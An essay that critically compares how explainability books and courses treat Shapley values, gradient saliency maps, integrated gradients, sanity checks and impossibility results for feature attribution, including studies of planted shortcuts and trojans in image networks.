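Having a guarantor is enough for approval, so paying off her debts would not change the decision, and the debts are irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. Yet the debts have a Shapley value of −0.125, while the guarantor has 0.375.

A defender of Shapley values can answer that −0.125 is correct. Debts do lower the chance of approval for someone whose other details are unknown, and the Shapley value includes that situation in its average. Huang and Marques-Silva instead ask what secures this particular decision. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they go too far when they call any tool based on Shapley values "fundamentally flawed", because they assume that a feature's importance has to mean relevance in their sense.

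Their examples of relevant features with a Shapley value of zero are more troubling, because someone who sees a zero probably won't investigate the feature, though they might if they saw a small wrong number. A relevant feature can get a zero when its contributions to different coalitions cancel out, much as opposite slopes cancel in a partial dependence plot.

It is also unclear how often this matters. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are functions with yes-or-no inputs for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The paper leaves the question of how common these functions are to future research.

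Huang and Marques-Silva argue that the formula counts coalitions it should ignore, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes a different measure that respects relevance. One way to build such a measure is to keep Shapley's formula but value a coalition at 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. An irrelevant feature then adds nothing to any coalition, so it gets zero, and every relevant feature gets a positive share. In the loan example, the guarantor gets 1 and the debts get 0.

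This repair has drawbacks. It suits decisions such as approve or reject, but guaranteeing a predicted price of exactly €300,000 would usually require every feature the model uses. Checking a guarantee also means considering every possible input, including combinations that never occur, which can be very hard for a large neural network. The repaired score also omits the direction of an effect, which the applicant often wants to know.

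## How do the books teach gradient saliency and integrated gradients?

Shapley values take a lot of computation for images, because a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. Gradient methods avoid this computation by using the network's internals. A network is a chain of simple functions, so software can start at the output and work backwards through the layers, multiplying slopes as it goes. One backward pass, called backpropagation, gives the slope of the output with respect to each pixel.

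In his chapter *Saliency Maps*, Molnar begins with the simplest of these methods, which he calls Vanilla Gradient. The network gives an image $x$ a score $S_c(x)$ for a class $c$, such as "greyhound", and the explanation is the gradient of that score:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Drawn as a picture, these slopes form a saliency map. A large positive slope means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the greyhound score. (Molnar once describes the method as the gradient of the loss, which is the training error. That would usually reverse the signs, but his formula is right.)

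Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the backward pass, a slope goes through a ReLU unchanged if the unit's input was positive and becomes zero if the input was negative. Two related methods change this rule to get cleaner pictures. DeconvNet keeps only positive slopes, whatever the unit's input was, and *guided backpropagation* keeps a slope only if both the slope and the unit's input are positive.

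| Input to the ReLU | Slope arriving from the layer above | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

After these changes, the numbers are no longer slopes of the network's output. Molnar works through a similar example for the first two methods but never defines guided backpropagation, although he later reports that it failed an important test.

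### When the slope is zero

Suppose $x$ measures how much of a cockatoo's crest is visible in a photograph, and a network's confidence that it shows a cockatoo is

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The confidence rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a plain gradient map would leave the crest blank. But with no crest the confidence would be 0, so the crest accounts for all of it. The slope correctly shows that a little more or less crest would make no difference, but it doesn't measure what the crest contributed, which is called the *saturation* problem.

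Molnar explains saturation with a neuron that has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each with a weight of −1, and a constant of 1. He says that its output is the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. But this neuron outputs $\max(0, 1 - a - b)$, which *falls* to 0 and stays there. He seems to have left out a final step, which subtracts this output from 1. With that step restored, his example is the cockatoo function with $x = a + b$. When both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, as with "superb" and "excellent" in the toy model of film reviews.

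*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives each feature's term in the sum, which is closer to a contribution than a slope is. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can address saturation. It doesn't in this case, because the input is 2 and the gradient is 0, so the product $2 \cdot 0$ is still 0. The method also gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, so if zero stands for black, a black cat's fur gets no credit for the label "cat".

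### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps are often speckled and hard to read. Grad-CAM gets smoother pictures by stopping the backward pass at the last *convolutional layer*. Such a layer slides small filters across its input and outputs a set of grids, called feature maps, each of which records where one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over each grid $A^k$, uses that average as the grid's weight, and adds up the weighted grids:

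$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The ReLU removes regions that count against the class, and the software then stretches the result over the photograph.

A lecture in the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) derives this averaging from CAM, an older method that works only for networks that average each feature map and feed the averages into one linear layer. If the layer gives feature map $k$ a weight of $w_k$, every cell in that map has a slope of $w_k / Z$, so the average slope, $\alpha_k$, is also $w_k / Z$. Grad-CAM then produces the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU and a constant scale. The averaging has no such derivation for other networks. In his course notes, *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) says that Grad-CAM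 has no simple theoretical justification and that it uses averaging because this works well in practice.

In *Explainability for Image Data*, a chapter of their O'Reilly handbook, Munn and Pitman warn that stretching the Grad-CAM grid to the size of the image can colour regions that had no influence on the prediction. They give the last grid of VGG-16, a widely used image network, as 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. That is its size after the final pooling step. Before that step the grid is 14 by 14, and each cell still has to cover 256 pixels. Munn and Pitman also list as an advantage that Grad-CAM needs only a forward pass, but their formula contains the slope of the class score, which requires a backward pass through the layers above the grid.

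SmoothGrad keeps the detail of individual pixels but reduces the speckle. It adds random noise to the image many times and averages the maps:

$$E_{\text{sg}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

According to Molnar, SmoothGrad's inventors suggest averaging over about 50 noisy copies of the image, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The idea is that slopes fluctuate wildly over tiny distances because training rewards a network for correct labels, not smooth slopes. SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. In the cockatoo example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes $x$ below 1 in only about 2% of the copies, so the average slope is about 0.02.

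### Adding up the slopes

*Integrated gradients*, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), repairs saturation by collecting slopes along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the cockatoo example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is $2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output. Bau points out that the sum over all pixels is an ordinary line integral, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the attributions always add up to the network's output minus its output for the baseline. Molnar calls this property *completeness*.

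Software can only approximate the integral, and completeness provides an easy way to check the approximation. With five steps, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. Munn and Pitman tell readers to add steps whenever the gap is larger than 0.05. They suggest starting with 10 to 30 steps, but say that getting the error under 5% may take a few thousand. Adebayo and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients on a linear model fails the same check, because an extra factor of ½ makes the attributions add up to only half the change in the output.

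The 2017 paper also justified the method with axioms. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide for newcomers, explains two of them. *Sensitivity* requires a feature to have a non-zero score if changing it from its baseline value changes the output. The plain gradient violates this axiom by giving the crest a score of zero. *Implementation invariance* requires the same scores for any two networks that agree on every input. The original claim was that only integrated gradients satisfied the chosen axioms, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples. It gives four other sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

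These attributions don't show how the inputs work together. When both inputs to Molnar's repaired neuron are 1, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each a score of 0.5. A model that computed $(a + b)/2$ would get the same scores, even though it requires both inputs for the full output and Molnar's neuron requires only one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges in its conclusion that the work addresses neither interactions between features nor the logic of the network.

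### Choosing a baseline

The cockatoo function gives a different answer for each starting point:

| Method at $x = 2$ | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline −1 | 2 |

As with Shapley values, each of the three integrated gradients results is correct for its own baseline. With a baseline of 1, the network's output is already at its maximum, so there is no change in output to attribute.

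The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. The formula multiplies each average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero however the network uses it. Munn and Pitman show that the map for a white cockatoo looks quite different with a white baseline, which gives pure white feathers zero. They also plot the network's confidence along the path from each baseline to the photograph. It jumps after about 15% of the way from black, 25% from white, and 90% from random noise. For special tasks they suggest a baseline that represents normal conditions, such as a photograph of the empty assembly line for a network that inspects products. This seems better than any plain colour, because the map then shows something that someone in the factory might want to know.

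Some of their other advice is less careful. They list changing the baseline among the ways to reduce the approximation error. In the cockatoo example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 removes the error, even with one step, but it also changes the attribution from 1 to 0, so it alters what is being calculated instead of making the calculation more accurate. They also present Blur Integrated Gradients as a way to do without a baseline, but the method starts from a blurred copy of the photograph, which is still a baseline, and someone has to decide how blurred it should be. At the blur strength in their example, the network classifies a goldfinch as a safety pin.

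They prefer the blurred version for the goldfinch because its map picks out the bird better, which shows only that the map is plausible.

Molnar covers integrated gradients much more briefly. He names it as a complete path method and warns that the reference image has a big effect, but gives no formula. Munn and Pitman's O'Reilly chapter, which includes working code, is the better source for the method. *Saliency mapping*, a chapter in Thampi's Manning book, applies saliency methods to breast cancer detection. Its overview lists integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and how to perform sanity checks among the topics. Munn and Pitman mention sanity checks only in one table entry.

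### Molnar's three photographs

Molnar compares the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM on three photographs classified by VGG-16. The network classifies a dog beside a copy of his book as a greyhound with a probability of 35%, a bowl of ramen as a soup bowl with 50%, and an octopus, wrongly, as an eel with 70%. He calls the maps "a bit of a mess". For the dog, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the animal and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. For the soup, SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl.

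Molnar says that the Grad-CAM map of the dog "makes no sense at all", but he also says that nobody knows the correct explanation, and a network that relied on the book in the image would produce this kind of map. *Occlusion*, an older method that Bau covers first in his notes, can test this directly. Researchers slide a small grey square over the image and record how far the score falls at each position. Covering the book with the square would show whether the greyhound score depends on it. A full map is slow because it takes hundreds of runs, and the choice of a grey square is arbitrary, but checking one suspicious region takes only one extra prediction.

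### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down to the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They repeated this with smaller networks on images of handwritten digits and clothes.

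In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorise more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one can't reflect the relationship between images and labels.

| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed substantially in both tests |
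| Grad-CAM | Changed in both tests |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change with random weights; some change with random labels, but still plausible |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | Almost no change with random weights |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs changed, but the outline of the object remained |

In one example, guided backpropagation was applied to a child's X-ray, using a network that estimated bone age and the same network with random weights. The two maps were almost indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have told from them whether the network had learned anything. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the failing methods had done very well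 on other measures of quality.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, but when the signs were removed, the maps stayed similar and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages. Both methods multiply by the image, so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradients are noise. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) therefore counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing and stresses that the numerical results sometimes did not match how the maps looked.

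The O'Reilly chapter's code draws integrated gradients by adding up absolute values over the colour channels, which discards the signs, the part that responded to the scrambling. A map with one colour for positive scores and another for negative scores would keep them. The chapter also calls Guided Grad-CAM an improvement on Grad-CAM, so a student who follows it would multiply Grad-CAM, which passed the test, by guided backpropagation, which failed it.

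Bau makes a different mistake. He writes as if scrambling left gradient maps in general nearly unchanged and names only Grad-CAM as an exception, but the plain gradient also passed the test.

The tests by Adebayo and colleagues are easy to pass. Even a method that turned the model's weights into meaningless speckle would pass them. Adebayo and colleagues call them sanity checks, not a verdict on existing methods.

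The failures are also open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task may have distorted the results, and repeats the checks on images built to contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights. On this evidence, the checks give no reason to prefer one method to the other. The earlier failures may have arisen because even a correct map of a single-object image looks much like the object's outline, which leaves little room for a visible difference between trained and random networks.

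The paper accepts that a map should depend on the model, and its result does not refute the X-ray example. Guided backpropagation can apparently indicate which of two objects a network uses, but a sharp outline of a single object does not show that the network has learned anything.

### Shifts and small changes

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network with the same weights, adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate. The second network gives the same output for each shifted image as the first gives for the original, so both have an accuracy of 98.3%.

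A network with one pixel shows what happens to the explanations. The first version computes $3x$ and the second $3x + 3$.

| | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the same pixel | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Output | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2.4 | 2.4 |

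The experimental results are consistent with this. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline each gave different maps for the two networks, while the plain gradient and guided backpropagation each gave the same maps for both.

Molnar misreports the study. He writes that the explanations changed, and lists DeepLIFT, Vanilla Gradient and integrated gradients as the methods studied. The Vanilla Gradient explanations did not change, and could not have, because both networks have the same gradient, as Molnar says in the previous sentence. Kindermans and colleagues also don't include DeepLIFT in their list of methods. A reader of the chapter would wrongly conclude that the problem affects Vanilla Gradient, which is the only one of the three methods immune to it.

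It is also debatable how much of the problem comes from integrated gradients itself. In the second coding, zero stands for white, so a baseline of zero compares the digit with a black image in one network and a white image in the other. Using black as the baseline in both networks fixes this. Kindermans and colleagues reply with a shift that adds a chequered pattern instead of a constant. With this shift, none of the baselines they tried for integrated gradients gives stable maps. But a baseline shifted in the same way as the images would give stable maps, because the shift cancels in the formula. Their result is best read as a warning to define the baseline as a picture rather than as a convenient number.

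Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered the photographs rather than the network. For 512 ImageNet images that a network classified correctly, they searched for tiny changes that would move the saliency map as far as possible without changing the label. They could, for example, shift the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Even random noise of the same size, which moved each pixel up or down by 8 units, left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in place for all three methods they tested. However, the random noise did not change the overall shape of the maps much. Single pixels in these maps are therefore unreliable, while the broad region can stay in place under random noise but not under a deliberate attack.

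The cockatoo function shows how this can happen. Its slope is 1 at $x = 0.99$ and 0 at $x = 1.01$, although the output barely changes. A deep network has many such kinks. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0.99 and 1 for the same two inputs, and Ghorbani and colleagues found it the hardest of the three methods to attack. It is still vulnerable when there are many pixels, because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and the way that sum is divided among the pixels can change.

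"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" makes a distinction that Molnar leaves out when he cites it as proof that these methods can be "very fragile". A plain gradient map correctly reports the slopes at both the original image and the altered one. The slopes differ between the two images, so the network itself is fragile. This doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan mattered, but it means that a better formula for slopes wouldn't solve the problem.

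### Scoring the maps

Researchers also rank saliency methods by deleting pixels, much as they test explanations of text by deleting words. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined two such metrics. One removes pixels in order of their supposed relevance and averages the fall in the network's confidence. The other changes one pixel at a time and correlates the fall in confidence with the pixel's saliency score. Both metrics require a choice of what to put in place of a pixel, and Tomsett and colleagues tried the average colour and random colours.

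The study compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on one small network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It treated each image as a rater that ranks the methods, then tested whether the raters agreed, as psychologists do with people. The two scores used to rate the methods varied a great deal between images, depended on details such as the colour used to replace pixels, and did not measure the same thing. A method that wins on average may therefore give a poor map for a particular image. Because the study used only one small network, it can't show how severe this problem is elsewhere.

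Tomsett and colleagues also warn against relying on axioms alone, since a map that gives every pixel the same score satisfies several of them. However, that map gives credit to pixels the network ignores, so it would fail the dummy axiom, which is on one of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's lists.

Tomsett and colleagues criticise the ranking of saliency methods by deletion scores. The scrambling tests inspired their study, and they state that these tests are not metrics. Molnar mistakenly presents the study as a criticism of the scrambling tests and concludes that "we are back to where we started". He ends by asking researchers to stop inventing saliency methods and to examine how they evaluate them. The scrambling test is an example of what he asks for, and students can run it on their own network in an afternoon.

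## How reliable are attributions, and do the books say so?

People who read an attribution usually want to know what the model would do if something changed. Liu and colleagues, for instance, studied the eligibility rules for cancer trials and took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) discuss this case and prove that Shapley values can't guarantee such conclusions.

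### What the theorem rules out

The problem already appears in a model with a single feature. Suppose $x$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and an analyst wants to explain the prediction for a case with $x = 1$. Here are three possible models:

| Output at $x=0$ | Output at $x=1$ | Output at $x=2$ | Average output | Shapley value at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −2/3 | +2/3 |
| −3 | 0 | 1 | −2/3 | +2/3 |
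| 1 | 0 | −3 | −2/3 | +2/3 |

With only one feature, the Shapley value is the output minus the average output, so it is the same for all three models. But moving $x$ either way lowers the first model's output, while raising $x$ increases the second's and lowers the third's. Models that behave identically near the case can also get different values. If the first model's output at 0 were 5 instead of −1, its Shapley value at $x = 1$ would be −4/3, even though its output between 1 and 2 would be unchanged.

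The theorem extends this to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity requires that, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

Now suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to choose between two accounts of what the output does as one feature moves a little from its actual value, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Specificity is the probability that she accepts the first account when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that she accepts the second when that one is true. Both are measured on the model where she does worst. For any rule she might use to read the attribution,

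$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

She could get a total of 1 by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

The theorem also requires the baseline to include some values outside the range she is asking about, which a training set almost always does. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't, and for them SHAP and integrated gradients do give the right direction.

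This result concerns the worst case, so a rule for reading SHAP values could be right about most of the models people train and still not beat the bound. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at average performance. They take models of the form $ax^n - x$, draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and report that at $x = 1$ the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. The printed statement seems to lack a condition. The range holds if the baseline values average zero, but with $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

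Their experiments are better evidence about practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the feature mattered locally at all. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. I would put less weight on the image result because the experiments tested single pixels, while people read saliency maps by region.

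Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs, which can take many runs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, provided that the output can't change too steeply. To answer the question for one feature of a loan model, though, a ceteris paribus plot needs only a few dozen predictions.

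### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they mostly meant that the methods picked different top features, or gave the top features a different order or sign. Nearly all accepted that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable.

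Krishna and colleagues measured how much attribution methods disagree by applying LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to models trained on tables, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image patches similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

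One of their measures overstates agreement. On the COMPAS data, they compare the top five features out of seven. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would share 3.6 on average, an agreement of 71%.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, so a feature can score positive in one and negative in the other without either method being wrong.

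The way people resolve these disagreements is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition can lead people to reject an explanation that correctly shows the model has learned something unexpected.

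Krishna and colleagues also asked about daily work. Only 14 participants answered, and 12 of them (86%) described using arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or having no way to resolve them.

Explanations can also conflict when the method stays the same and the model changes. Suppose two features are nearly copies of each other, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking (in a different sense from Bilodeau's) can't have ties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) builds on this kind of conflict to prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A computer has checked a version of the proof, which rules out errors in the logic but doesn't establish whether the three requirements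 are the right ones. A bank that retrains its model every month should therefore expect the top reason for a refusal to change even if the decisions barely do.

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations disagree less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for them to control the amount of disagreement during training. This may be harmless if it produces a simpler network, but agreement that a developer can train into a model is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

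### Looking for an unknown shortcut

An attribution is most valuable when it reveals a flaw that nobody suspected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions can do this by planting flaws in networks. They pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. Adding the tag to an X-ray from another group switched the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time in the networks they counted as defective, and less than 10% of the time in the normal ones. They repeated the test with knee X-rays and dog photographs, and with two other shortcuts, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

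They then compared each saliency map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps look identical.

| Images and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
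| Dog breeds, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the maps match the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag almost as closely when the network ignores the tag as when it uses it. With the plain gradient, the match is slightly closer when the network ignores the tag. Large blank areas may inflate all of these scores, since the ideal map is blank nearly everywhere, but the two networks are still hard to tell apart. This is even harder for an engineer who happens to look only at images without the tag, because the map has no tag to highlight. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

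Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for the defective classifier:

| What participants saw | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
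| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

They conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had no warning. This is a little harsh, since every explanation lowered the median from 4 to 3 and they mark those differences as statistically significant. The explanations made people less confident in a bad model, but not enough to reject it. Some of that drop may have been general doubt, because people who saw the influential training examples also gave the sound model only a 3.

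*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a single measure for all types of explanation. That would be an improvement, because Adebayo and colleagues evaluated saliency maps by visual similarity and the other two types with a statistical test, so their results don't show which type works best.

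Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 *trojans* of three types in image networks. A trojan is a hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave whenever it appears in an input. In a preliminary evaluation, 16 attribution and saliency tools had difficulty finding the triggers. Casper and colleagues point out that such tools analyse a network on a particular dataset, so they can easily miss behaviour that the dataset doesn't bring out. The paper also tests seven methods that construct new inputs instead, much like the feature visualization in Molnar's chapter on learned features. It notes that interpretability tools have rarely found previously unknown bugs.

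Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists understood interpretability tools poorly and couldn't use them effectively to debug models.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, who helped extend permutation importance to all models, argued in a 2019 paper that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable by design. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it usually can't tell where.

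The usual reply is that black boxes are more accurate, and Krishna and colleagues give it themselves. But their own models don't support it for tabular data:

| Model | Accuracy on COMPAS | Accuracy on German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The logistic regression does as well as the neural network on one dataset and better on the other. It trails the random forest by one point, or two applicants out of 200. Anyone puzzled by six conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network could have used the regression and read its coefficients. Rudin's advice is much harder to follow for photographs and long texts, where usually no readable model has similar accuracy. Supposedly interpretable models can also make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes, according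 to work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that Krishna and colleagues cite.

A better reply is that an attribution doesn't have to imitate the model. Rudin's argument applies most directly to surrogates, which try to reproduce the model's predictions. Other attributions answer narrower questions, and they can answer them exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always tell whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, as long as the model has a slope at that point. Exact Shapley values with marginal replacement also support one firm conclusion: if the applicant's age has a non-zero value, the model uses age. (A value of zero doesn't prove that it doesn't.)

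I find this reply partly convincing. The method gives a good answer to an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses age at all, but an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan needs a different one.

### How Molnar's book absorbs the bad news

Molnar's third edition came out after all of these results except the 2026 theorem. He deals with many of the negative findings on attribution in two chapters, *Shapley Values* and *Saliency Maps*:

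| Negative result | Year | Treatment in the two chapters | Advice that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes to an image can move the map | 2017 | Reported under limitations | Use several methods |
| Shifting every pixel value can change the map | 2017 | Reported under limitations, with an error | Use several methods |
| Some maps hardly change when the network is scrambled | 2018 | Reported under limitations | None |
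| Scores that rank saliency methods are unreliable | 2019 | Reported under limitations, but misread | Wait for more research |
| Conditional Shapley values can credit unused features | 2019 | Mentioned under limitations, with the wrong axiom | None |
| SHAP may do no better than guessing about local changes | 2022 | Mentioned under limitations | Add a ceteris paribus or ICE plot |
| Methods often disagree | 2022 | Absent | None |
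| Maps can miss real shortcuts and flag unused ones | 2022 | Absent | None |
| Attribution tools struggle to find planted triggers | 2023 | Absent | None |

Molnar does a respectable job of reporting the methods' weaknesses for an introductory book. But he lists most of them after explaining the method, when readers have already learned to produce the charts, and they rarely change his advice.

Molnar's treatment of Bilodeau and colleagues is the best of these. He cites their paper where he warns that a Shapley value doesn't show which way the prediction would move if the feature changed, and he recommends a second plot that does show this.

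However, he doesn't tell readers that their result is a theorem or that it also covers integrated gradients. He also lists completeness as a strength of Shapley values and says that they "deliver a full explanation", but completeness is one of the two properties from which the impossibility follows. A student who reads the lists of strengths and weaknesses separately won't notice that completeness helps cause the weakness.

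The other books cover reliability unevenly. Biecek and Burzykowski published *Explanatory Model Analysis* in 2021, too early for the last four results in the table, and they leave out the gradient methods that the first four results are about. They do warn about using SHAP on models that aren't additive. The LMU Munich course covers LIME's pitfalls frankly but still praises the theory behind Shapley values.

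Of the two handbooks with chapters on saliency maps, Thampi's explains how to run the scrambling tests, while Munn and Pitman's barely mentions them. Munn and Pitman's chapter recommends Guided Grad-CAM, and its readers could learn that a test exists without learning that it counts against this method.

### Does a second method help?

Molnar's main remedy for fragile saliency maps is a box that tells readers to "always validate explanations with multiple methods". This works only if the methods make different mistakes. SmoothGrad is an average of plain gradients, so its agreement with the plain gradient adds little. When a model has a single feature, all complete methods must give the same score for the same baseline, so they would all give +2/3 for each of the three models above. In the experiment with dog photographs, all four methods highlighted a tag that the network ignored.

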